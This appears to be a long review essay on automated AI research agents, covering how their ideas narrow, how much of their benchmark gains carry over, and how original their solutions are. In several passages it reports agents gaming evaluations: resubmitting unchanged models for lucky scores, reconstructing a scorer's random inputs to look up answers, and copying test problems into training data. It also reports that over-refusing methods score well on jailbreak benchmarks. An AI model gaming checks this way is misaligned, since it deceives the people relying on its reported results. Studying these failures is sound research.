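He and colleagues measured the variety of the accepted edits in several ways. They compared the text of the code changes in the 20 most recent edits, and used a program to group one-sentence descriptions of the edits by meaning. They also sorted the edits into nine categories, such as optimizer settings, network design and data, and calculated the entropy across these categories.

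Over 500 rounds, the text of the edits stayed about as varied as at the start, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50–70%. On the instruction task, the entropy over the nine categories fell from 1.76 to 1.18 in 300 rounds, roughly equivalent to going from using six categories equally often to using three.

In the first 60 rounds of one run on the pretraining task, the agent adjusted the optimizer, replaced a component of the network and doubled the length of the passages the model learned from. Later it mostly adjusted the learning rate. In round 257 it lengthened the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises, from 200 steps to 240, and in round 289 it cut it to 220. By round 200, 74% of the accepted edits on this task changed the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule.

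The narrowing doesn't seem to depend on how He and colleagues measured it. They found it with other grouping software, with categories redrawn at random, and when three people labeled 300 of the edits by hand. It also appeared with two other language models and with a different coding tool.

He and colleagues explain the narrowing as a feedback loop. Language models have read about far more changes to learning rates than to loss functions, so they propose such changes more often. Small adjustments also raise the score more reliably than ambitious changes, which often make things worse. And the agent sees a history of its accepted edits, which encourages it to propose more of the same. If $\pi(c)$ is the share of proposals in category $c$ and $\alpha(c)$ is the share of those that the loop accepts, then

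$$\text{share of accepted edits in } c = \frac{\pi(c)\,\alpha(c)}{\sum_k \pi(k)\,\alpha(k)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all proposals adjust settings and half introduce new designs, and the loop accepts 40% of the adjustments and 10% of the designs. Adjustments then make up 80% of the accepted proposals. If the agent's next proposals have the same 80:20 split and the acceptance rates stay the same, adjustments make up 94% of the next accepted batch. This happens even if all of the largest possible improvements are new designs.

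### How much of the gain carried over

After 300 rounds, the agent's gains on the held-out tests were only 38–49% as large as its in-loop gains. For comparison, He and colleagues ran a version of the loop that picked edits at random from 200 that the language model had written at the start. Its in-loop gains were about half as large as the agent's, but 74–81% of them carried over. Multiplying the in-loop gain by the share that carried over gives the held-out gain:

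| Task | Agent | Random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.142 × 0.41 = 0.058 | 0.073 × 0.78 = 0.057 |
| Instructions | 8.9 × 0.46 = 4.1 | 4.1 × 0.81 = 3.3 |
| Mathematics | 11.7 × 0.38 = 4.4 | 5.6 × 0.74 = 4.1 |
| Prompts | 9.4 × 0.49 = 4.6 | 5.0 × 0.79 = 4.0 |

The pretraining figures are reductions in the model's average error, and the others are percentage points. On pretraining, the agent's in-loop gain was nearly twice that of the random edits, but its gain on other text was barely larger. On the remaining tasks, the agent was ahead by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This lead may be luck, because each task had only three runs, and the in-loop gains of the random edits had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9 points between runs.

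The random edits came from the same language model, so the model could evidently produce some useful ideas from the beginning. The 300 rounds of feedback from the score added little.

A low carry-over could mean that the held-out tests measure something else. To check this, He and colleagues tried 12 changes already known to be useful, and on average 93% of their gains carried over, compared with 11% for eight changes designed to exploit the in-loop test. This is fairly convincing, but the held-out tests use different kinds of material from the in-loop test, whereas Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs were the same kind as the originals. He and colleagues did not try the pretraining programs on fresh text from the original source, so some of the missing gains may be real improvements that apply only to that kind of text.

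A longer run made the problem worse. On the instruction task, only 31% of the in-loop gain carried over after 1,000 rounds, compared with 46% after 300, though He and colleagues had the budget for only one 1,000-round run.

### Making the agent vary its edits

Turning up the randomness of the language model's output, a common suggestion for getting more varied ideas, barely helped. He and colleagues' own remedy changes the loop in three ways:

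- The agent proposes eight edits at a time, and the loop picks one at random, giving more weight to rare categories. A category that makes up half of the last 20 accepted edits gets a weight of 2, and one that makes up a twentieth gets a weight of 20.
- The loop rejects any edit whose description is too similar to one of the last 200 it accepted.
- Every ten rounds, the loop checks the program on a second set of tests. If the in-loop gain has pulled too far ahead, it goes back to an earlier version. The agent never sees the scores on these tests.

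With all three changes, the average in-loop gain was only about 2% smaller, and 74–82% of it carried over to the second set of tests. The gains there rose to 0.108 on pretraining and to 7.0, 8.5 and 7.6 points on the other tasks, 1.7 to 2.1 times those of the ordinary agent or the random edits. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the loop used the same tests to decide when to go back. On a third set that the loop never used, 74% of the gain carried over on average, compared with 41% for the ordinary agent.

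Variety seems to explain part of the improvement. With only the two changes that encourage variety, 67% of the gain carried over to the third set. With only the regular check on other tests, 62% carried over, and the agent's ideas narrowed nearly as much as before. A loop's results can therefore become more reliable without its ideas becoming much more varied.

It is less clear that a broader range of categories caused the improvement. Under He and colleagues' explanation, favoring rare categories should restore more variety than rejecting near-repeats, because it acts on the cause of the narrowing. But rejecting near-repeats restored more. The ordinary agent lost 68% of its distinct kinds of change over a run, compared with 46% when the loop only favored rare categories and 39% when it only rejected near-repeats. The main benefit may have come from stopping the agent from adjusting the same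 few settings until some combination happened to suit the validation data.

### Agents that agreed on a method and still succeeded

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that their agents often settled on one kind of method and still found solutions that worked elsewhere. The study covered ten kinds of unwanted behavior in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to retrain a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

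Each team optimized three to five benchmarks at once. If $c_b$ is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closes on benchmark $b$, the in-loop score over $n$ benchmarks is the geometric mean:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b} \qquad\qquad \text{in-loop score} = \Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\Big)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third. The ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is 0. A method that closes 30% of the gap on each benchmark has a geometric mean of 30%. An agent therefore gains nothing by exploiting one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

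The agents also never saw the test questions. Before each training run, another AI system read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The evaluation disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. Yet for all ten behaviors, the method with the best in-loop score also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost all cases, the selected methods reduced the unwanted behavior in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor.

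The safeguards missed some damage. Scores on a test of following exact instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the check because its samples were too small to distinguish such drops from chance. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, which exploits the best-of-many effect described earlier.

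Using several benchmarks was crucial. When a team optimized for only one benchmark of prompt injection, in which a document contains hidden instructions to the model, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, three teams were each given a different benchmark to optimize. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but their best methods made almost no difference on average on the benchmarks they had not seen. On two of the three benchmarks, methods that made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, scored far higher than the methods that passed the check for excessive refusal.

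### How far variety fell

Chen and colleagues' appendix shows more narrowing of the agents' ideas than their main text suggests. In the main text, they write that diversity "stays roughly flat with a slight decline", which describes the average over all ten behaviors. They measured diversity as the entropy of the method families divided by its maximum possible value, and the average stayed near 0.5 throughout. According to the appendix, most individual teams narrowed to a single mechanism part-way through, while three kept exploring to the end.

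These statements can all be true only if the typical collapse was smaller than a fall from 0.5 to 0.1, or if variety grew in some of the other teams. If seven teams had fallen that far while the other three held steady, the average would have ended at 0.22. The starting average of 0.5 also means that the agents never spread their attempts evenly over the available families.

Entropy fell much more in a separate experiment on jailbreaks. Some teams started with five different ideas from human researchers, others shared one human idea, and others had none. Entropy started at 1.9 bits for the teams with five ideas and 1.5 bits for those with one. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. A team would have an entropy of 0.4 bits if 92% of its methods came from one family and 8% from another.

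Chen and colleagues conclude that variety did not predict success. Part of their evidence is that scores kept improving while variety stayed roughly flat, but they plot the best score so far, which can't go down whatever happens to variety. The jailbreak experiment is a better test, because they deliberately varied the starting ideas. The teams with five human ideas did no better than the others, and those with none finished slightly ahead. But the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, so the experiment can't show what effect lasting variety would have had.

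The timing of the gains also suggests that early exploration mattered. Across the ten behaviors, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run, before most teams had settled on one mechanism.

### Requiring novelty

In two further runs, Chen and colleagues allowed an agent to test only surprising methods. An AI judge searched the literature and rated each proposal from 1 to 100, and only those above 60 could go ahead. The table compares the best methods found with and without this filter.

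| Behavior | Novelty without filter | Novelty with filter | Effect of filter on in-loop score | Effect of filter on conduct in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 | 64 | Higher | Worse |
| Power seeking | 42 | 66 | About the same | Much better |

The filter clearly made the winning methods more novel, but its practical value was mixed. On sycophancy it raised the in-loop score, but the resulting model did only slightly better than the untrained one in the audit. Unusual methods, like familiar ones, can evidently overfit their benchmarks. However, there was only one filtered run for each behavior, so luck could explain either result.

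Human researchers' ideas for the same two behaviors scored 36 and 41 for novelty, so by this measure the unfiltered agents were about as original as people. The agents' best methods also scored higher than the best human idea on all seven behaviors for which Chen and colleagues collected human proposals. However, this comparison favored the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each team of agents had roughly 150 scored attempts.

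### Training models to propose ideas

In the experiments above, the language model stays the same and only the history it sees changes. Researchers can also train the model by rewarding it when its ideas work, which seems to narrow its ideas even more.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into code and runs it. One task was to improve a program based on the NanoGPT speedrun. In each round a model proposed 128 ideas, and the reward for each was 1 divided by the resulting program's error, or 0 if the code failed. Over 68 rounds the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no upward trend. Even at the end, the average was below the unmodified program's reward of about 0.307, partly because so many ideas failed to run.

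Two simple kinds of idea made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 in the last. One replaced a standard component of the network with a similar one, and the other averaged the network's parameters over recent training steps. Si and colleagues also found that ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and that the model learned to reason less.

Rewarding each idea by its own result encourages a high average score, but researchers usually want one outstanding idea. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50%, while a risky one scores 70% one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The risky idea averages 7%, so training discourages it, even though a batch of 128 independent risky ideas would almost certainly include one that scores 70%.

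Si and colleagues got better results with an evolutionary search that left the model untrained. In each round after the first, some ideas had to combine earlier successes and others had to differ from earlier ideas. The search cut the NanoGPT training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. On their other task, training a model to solve mathematics problems, ten rounds of search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. Two of the three language models they tried stopped improving early. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also worked on other data or larger models, so some of these gains may be as specific to the in-loop score as those of He and colleagues' agent.

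Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained models on the history of real software projects to propose improvements to a company's recommendation system. A second model, the verifier, learned from past results to predict how useful a change would be, and its predictions served as rewards. During training with these rewards, measures of variety in wording changed by 2–8%, while measures of variety in methods worsened by 18–29%. Rewards rose on the task the model trained on but fell slightly on others.

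A more accurate verifier made the narrowing worse:

| How often the verifier ranked two ideas correctly | Share of ideas from the most common family |
|---|---|
| 55% | 49.1% |
| 67% | 58.8% |
| 83% | 62.5% |

A verifier that is right 55% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, so it can't consistently reward any one family, but an accurate verifier keeps rewarding whichever family does best on average. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of bonuses, a better measure does not stop workers from neglecting what it leaves out.

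Zou and colleagues' remedy removes some of the advantage that a whole family enjoys. For an idea $i$ from family $c$, the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde{R}_i = R_i - \beta\, s\, \varphi(c)$$

Here $\varphi(c)$ is how many standard deviations the family's usual reward is above the average for all families. The spread of rewards among the ideas under comparison is $s$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.2, an idea from a family one standard deviation above average loses 0.1, and one from a family one standard deviation below average gains 0.1. The best idea in each family keeps its original reward, so the correction mainly affects weaker variations of it.

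On a test built from NanoGPT speedrun records, ordinary reward training raised the share of the most common family from 41.5% to 62.1%. With the remedy, the share was 33.5%. The practical benefit on the company's system was smaller. At least one of the model's top three ideas worked 83% of the time with the remedy and 79% without it. Its top idea worked 69% of the time with the remedy and 68% without it.

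Zou and colleagues also report a larger advantage in a simulation of 30 rounds. However, the simulation awards each family's largest past gains first, so a model that keeps returning to one family is bound to make smaller gains over time.

### Good methods and habits

He and colleagues' results look much worse than Chen and colleagues', partly because the two groups measure different things. Chen and colleagues mainly check whether a model beats its untrained version on held-out tests. He and colleagues' ordinary agent also met that standard, improving all eight of the held-out scores they report. But He and colleagues measure how much of the in-loop gain carried over to held-out tests, which is a harder standard to meet.

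Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that the last gains on a benchmark are worth little. On a 10-point scale of harmful behavior, the auditor gave the untrained prompt-injection model 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5, and the winner 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than the mid-ranked method.

Some of the difference is real, though, and the best-supported explanation is the number of benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimized a single benchmark, as He and colleagues' agent did throughout, their gains mostly failed to carry over. Safeguards probably mattered too, since regularly checking He and colleagues' agent on other tests raised its carry-over from 41% to 62%.

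The length and structure of the runs may also have contributed. He and colleagues' agent edited one program for 300 rounds and accepted only edits that improved the same score, so small adaptations to the validation data could accumulate. Chen and colleagues' teams tested about 160 methods per behavior and trained the original model afresh for each one. But their agents borrowed code from one another, so some adaptation could still have passed from method to method. Nobody has varied only the length or only the structure in Chen and colleagues' setup, so it's hard to say how much either matters.

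Low variety can mean that an agent has found a good method or that it has fallen into a habit. Entropy alone can't distinguish these, but forbidding the favorite method can help. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search allowing only ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers. The best methods closed 4.5–6.0% of the gap, compared with 26.4% in the unrestricted run. When the researchers also allowed one form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%. The agents' preference for self-distillation therefore seems to have been justified, although this comparison used only in-loop scores and one run for each restriction.

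On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, Chen and colleagues' agents also switched from supervised training to preference optimization about halfway through, when the latter began to perform better. The agent in He and colleagues' study did better on held-out tests when the loop stopped it from repeating itself, which suggests that many of its late adjustments to the learning rate were habitual.

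## Studies of what research agents' best solutions contain

An agent that keeps returning to one kind of method may still have found a new one. Entropy can't show whether it has, so somebody has to look at the solutions themselves. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 252 solutions by research agents and judged that three took a new approach.

### Three new approaches in 252 solutions

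In June and July 2026, Li and colleagues gave 36 tasks to seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Most of the tasks involved speeding up programs, solving puzzles or training models. Each task started with a working but deliberately poor program, and the model had 2 to 12 hours to raise the program's automatic score, which ran from 0 to 1. Every model attempted every task three times, and the researchers kept only its best attempt at each, which left 252 solutions.

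Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the solutions into eight types, based on the agents' notes and code changes. The largest type, with 111 solutions (44.0%), was stacks of known techniques. Sixteen solutions (6.3%) exploited the scoring, and three (1.2%) took a new approach. The other types cover simpler work, such as adjusting settings or replacing a slow algorithm with a textbook one.

On a text-search task, for example, one agent built an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. It then spent more than 20 rounds adding other standard speedups and ended up combining about a dozen techniques.

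One of the three new approaches sabotaged an image-recognition network. The task was to push its accuracy below 12% by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored numbers. The usual technique estimates how much each bit affects the error and searches through the most influential ones. An agent running on LongCat 2.0 instead looked for a weak point in the network's structure and found a few bits in the layers that rescale signals, where a little damage disrupts all the later computation. The other two were a way to predict the next frame of a video from motion and a circuit that compares numbers without spare working bits. All three used familiar components in an unexpected way.

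Some of the shortcuts also took ingenuity. One task was to count the edits separating the two strings in each of a million pairs. An agent worked out how the scoring program generated its random pairs, recreated them all before the timer started, and looked up the stored answers. It got a perfect score, but Li and colleagues never count a shortcut as a new approach.

Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5, two of the strongest models, produced any of the three new approaches. If all seven models were equally likely to produce each one, this would happen about 36% of the time. Three cases are too few to show whether better models are more original.

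### What the count can miss

The 1.2% figure is probably too low even by the study's own definition. Li and colleagues instructed the classifier to label doubtful cases as not new, because they considered a false claim of novelty worse than a missed one. People then reviewed only the solutions the classifier had labeled new, so nobody would have caught a new idea that it misclassified as routine.

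They gave the classifier no worked example of a new approach, so that it wouldn't look for copies of one. But their list of signs of novelty included turning a bit-flipping attack into a search for the weight whose removal makes the network collapse, which is very close to what LongCat's agent did. The classifier may have found it harder to recognize equally new ideas on other tasks.

Choosing the best of three attempts also favors methods that score well immediately. If an agent tried a new idea in one attempt but scored slightly higher with a combination of old techniques in another, the new idea never reached the classifier.

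Agents had little reason to be original on these tasks. On the text-search task, a second agent got a perfect score with an inverted index and a few small changes, so a more inventive solution could not have scored higher. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion may not extend to more open-ended discovery. Their count is good evidence that agents rarely use new methods to raise scores on well-understood problems, but it doesn't strongly suggest that they can't invent any.

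An agent's memory may keep it from trying some ideas, but erasing that memory can also make its work worse. On 32 of the tasks, Li and colleagues erased an agent's memory and notes about halfway through, leaving it only the current program. For six of the seven models, the next version was worse on average than when the agent kept its memory. In one case, though, an agent whose memory had been erased returned to an algorithm it had dropped after a slow first trial, and this time made it work.

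### Whether human work would pass

Nobody appears to have applied this test to human benchmark papers, so it is unclear whether 1.2% is unusually low. In most of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, the authors claimed novelty, but they were describing their own work. In the closest comparison, by Chen and colleagues, an AI judge gave human and agent ideas similar novelty ratings on two problems.

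Under Li and colleagues' rules, a combination of known techniques is not new, however many it contains. AlexNet transformed its field, but it would probably fail their test because it combined an old design with faster chips and several known improvements.

Many metric-learning papers would probably count as new approaches because they proposed new training rules, but Musgrave and colleagues found that these rules brought little real gain. Human researchers might well produce new approaches more often than agents do without making more progress.

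A direct comparison would be easy to start, because each of the 36 tasks already has a reference solution by a human expert, and the same classifier could sort these. With just 36 solutions, it could detect only a large difference, and the experts may have set out to demonstrate the standard technique. Sorting the human records in the NanoGPT speedrun would be a useful second check.

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working research agents and found that only 38% had a reported method for checking novelty.

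### Agents asked for new methods

In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to invent methods. Each of the 140 tasks concerns one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimizer, and the agent can edit little else. The agent sees the code of at least three strong human methods and has to beat them in several settings. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. No human method wins on every measure, so the best human method for each task scores 42.6 on average across tasks.

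| Area | Best human method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| Optimization and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.9 |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 | 31.9 |
| Deep learning | 41.3 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| AI for science | 43.3 | 28.2 | 34.4 |

The agents beat the best human methods in some areas and fell well short in others. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. The agents rarely introduced new components, and when they did, they usually gave no reason why those components should work.

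So agents remain unoriginal even when asked to be original, which answers one objection to Li and colleagues' count. But Lyu and colleagues allowed each agent only three test runs per task, and few human researchers could invent a good optimizer in three experiments. Showing each agent several strong methods may also have encouraged it to combine them.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave each agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model on a single benchmark. The agents could use any training method and almost any data. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained.

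Every agent relied mainly on supervised training. Only agents running on Claude added reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. The agents put most of their effort into data and settings, and wrote up to ten versions of the same training program. Relying on supervised training was partly sensible, because much of the available gain came from teaching the model to follow instructions and format its answers correctly, which supervised training does easily. Chen and colleagues' agents, which had many more attempts, did switch to other methods on some problems.

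Rank and colleagues also found that agents cheated. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, broke the rules on test data in 12 of 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions.

Newer models get higher scores on this test. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with one of the four starting models, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. On *NatureBench*, a set of 90 tasks from papers in *Nature* journals, individual agents matched or beat up to 47.8% of the published results and clearly beat up to 17.8%. These results show that agents can compete with published human work, but a higher score doesn't show that the method behind it was new.

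### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can do original work. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems and had completely solved 63% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 78 of the results (21%) are counterexamples and that most are general proofs. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

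By Leech and colleagues' count, other kinds of result outnumber counterexamples in OpenAI's release by almost four to one. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying a huge number of cases, so if AI had produced mostly counterexamples, its success might owe more to search than to new ideas.

That count doesn't measure originality directly, because a general proof can also combine known techniques. But routine use of a standard technique is unlikely to solve an open problem that experts have worked on for decades. Solving one usually requires at least an unexpected combination of techniques, which Li and colleagues also found in their three new approaches. On their text-search task, by contrast, a textbook method was enough for full marks.

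In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) also praises the proofs, citing "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers", and expects mathematicians who understand those ideas to find other uses for them. He wrote this within days of the release, so it is an informed first impression, not a count. Sorting the proofs by type, as Li and colleagues sorted programs, would be more informative, especially if a sample of human proofs were sorted the same way.

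### Why a proof checker leaves room for unusual ideas

A new training method usually counts only if it beats the current best, which other people may have tuned for years, so a clumsy first version of a good idea can fail on a benchmark. In mathematics, a long and ugly proof still counts if it is correct.

Proof checkers also remove the noise that makes rare successes hard to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent tries 1,000 unusual ideas. One raises a benchmark score by 2 points and the others do nothing, but each measured score includes noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The chance that the useful idea gets the highest score is

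$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-2)\,\Phi(x)^{999}\,dx \approx 0.12$$

Here $\varphi(x-2)$ is the bell curve for the useful idea's score, and $\Phi(x)^{999}$ is the chance that all the other scores are below $x$. The agent would pick a worthless idea 88% of the time. Testing every idea 16 times would cut the noise to a quarter of a point and almost always reveal the useful idea, but it would take 16,000 tests instead of 1,000. A proof checker, by contrast, can immediately identify one correct proof among 1,000 attempts.

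OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems. The failures used computing time but need not mislead anyone if a computer checks the proofs. Benchmark noise, however, misled one of Li and colleagues' agents, which was choosing training data. A model trained on one early choice scored 52% on 50 questions, compared with 48% for the untrained model. The standard error was 7 points, but the agent spent about eight rounds pursuing the result. On the full set of 541 questions, none of its choices beat the untrained model.

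Small experiments can mislead agents too. On five language-model training tasks, Lyu and colleagues let agents replace two full-size test runs with up to 20 smaller ones. The agents could then try more ideas, but most did worse. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work through June 2026, similarly finds that AI is strongest on tasks with an external check and weak at producing genuinely new ideas. The mathematical results since then suggest that this weakness depends partly on the kind of problem.

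However, the checker alone doesn't explain the mathematical results, which came from newer, unreleased models working on problems that mathematicians had already chosen and stated precisely. To separate these effects, researchers could give one model both kinds of task with the same computing budget.

Proof checking also has gaps. Only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 372. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting, and an incomplete proof gets no partial credit, so researchers still need another way to recognize a promising start.

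### Systems that keep varied candidates

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and automatic tests to score them. Autoresearch keeps only its best program so far, but AlphaEvolve keeps many. It divides them into separate populations, called islands, so that one early success can't immediately displace everything else. It also borrows from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by their characteristics and keeps the best of each kind. A short, slow program can then survive beside a long, fast one even if its score is lower, and, as in novelty search, it can become the starting point for a better one.

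Rank and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with genuine algorithmic discoveries. Ding and colleagues group it with theorem provers and with FunSearch, which has produced new mathematical results and, like AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to propose programs. All of these systems use an automatic test, rather than the language model's own assessment, to determine which proposals succeed.

Keeping varied candidates has worked less well on machine-learning tasks. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 tasks, with the same language model and 100 steps per run. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, produced the most distinct kinds of program but stayed closest to the starting code. Its average improvement was 0.151 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. The best agent scored 0.193, and Autoresearch, a much simpler system, scored 0.192.

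Across all the runs, the number of distinct kinds of program had almost no correlation with the final improvement (0.012). *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version with eight tasks, found that more varied agents did better. The newer comparison is larger and better controlled, but it pools tasks on which the average improvement ranged from 0.01 to 0.89. Differences this large could hide a benefit of variety within some tasks.

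There is some sign of such a benefit. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped, but sixth of seven on tasks where most changes failed. Zou, Lam and colleagues built the seventh agent to start like autoresearch and explore several branches once progress stalled. It had the highest average improvement, 0.208.

Lyu and colleagues found a different problem when they ran OpenEvolve on some of their tasks and let it see scores from two of the three test settings. Its scores held steady or rose in those two settings but fell in the hidden third. A varied population of candidates can still overfit an incomplete test if every candidate has to do well on it.

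These results fit the idea that keeping varied candidates helps most when improvements are rare and the test is reliable. Open mathematical problems are an extreme case, because nearly every attempt fails and a computer can check whether one succeeds. However, the results come from OpenEvolve rather than AlphaEvolve, and 100 steps may be too few for several populations to develop.

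## Evidence on effects across a whole field

An agent that keeps returning to one kind of method makes its own run less varied, but many such runs would narrow a field only if they settled on the same method. Suppose 100 agents choose among four method families and each ends up using just one. The field is as varied as it can be if 25 agents settle on each family, and it has no variety if all 100 settle on the same one, such as adjusting the learning rate.

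The entropy of the field is the sum of two parts. If $p_r(c)$ is the share of run $r$'s attempts that fall in family $c$, and $\bar p(c)$ is the average of that share over all $R$ runs, then

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r H(p_r)}_{\text{variety within runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r\sum_c p_r(c)\log_2\frac{p_r(c)}{\bar p(c)}}_{\text{differences between runs}}$$

The first part is 0 in both versions of the example. The second part is 2 bits when the agents split evenly and 0 when they all agree.

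The experiments on automated research loops mainly measured variety within a single run. The explanation He et al. give for the narrowing suggests that variety between runs would also be small. If language models favor learning-rate changes because they have read about so many of them, separate runs should drift toward the same edits. Checking this requires comparing many researchers or many runs.

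### Scientists who use AI tools

The largest body of such evidence comes from the natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026). According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. The results therefore concern scientists who use AI as a tool, and provide little direct evidence about people who develop it.

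A language model identified the papers that had used AI, with an F1-score of 0.875 when compared with experts' labels. This score combines the share of selected papers that had used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found. If the two shares were equal, one in eight selected papers would not have used AI, and the model would have missed one in eight papers that had.

*New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, from the University of Chicago, reports that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier. It also reports that AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller volume of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

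Labeling errors probably don't explain the smaller range of topics. Random errors would mix the two kinds of paper together and make the difference look smaller than it is, but errors that depended on the topic could make it look larger or smaller.

Showing that AI caused the difference is harder. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, or may already have worked on popular subjects with plenty of data. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about the study from co-author James Evans's group, describes AI adoption as "associated with" the contraction. It attributes the contraction to local incentives that push scientists to improve on what they already know, and those incentives would exist without AI.

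A science also doesn't necessarily narrow when the scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics. Suppose half of all biologists use AI and study 95 topics, while the other half study the same 95 and five more. Biology still covers 100 topics, and it would lose the last five only if the biologists who study them also started using AI.

The career advantages of using AI could matter more in the long run than the 4.63% narrowing of topics. If scientists who use AI publish three times as much and lead groups sooner, their taste in topics could spread through their students, much as careless methods spread in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Hao and colleagues' figures are compatible with this conjecture but are not a test of it.

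### Agents with no score to raise

Experiments can avoid selection bias in who uses AI by giving people and AI agents the same task. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

In June 2026, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times from the same instructions, with no memory of its other attempts. The table compares these attempts with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

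| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates per team or run | 15.9 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Estimates showing no clear effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Estimates showing that immigration clearly reduces support | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Estimates showing that it clearly increases support | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

The agents did not converge on one standard analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex's analyses were as varied as the human teams' and that Claude Code's were more varied. None of the agents' statistical models was identical to any of the humans'.

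The number of estimates overstates variety because an agent can produce dozens by recombining a few choices. Claude Code made three times as many estimates as the human teams, but its conclusions were more uniform, and it rarely found that immigration increased support.

The agents' plans were also more alike than the human teams'. The agents planned between 14 and 21 combinations of outcome and immigration measure in every run, while the human teams planned anywhere from 4 to 21. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs. The two agents, which come from rival companies, differed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one measure of support. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both agents chose a more uniform set of questions than people did.

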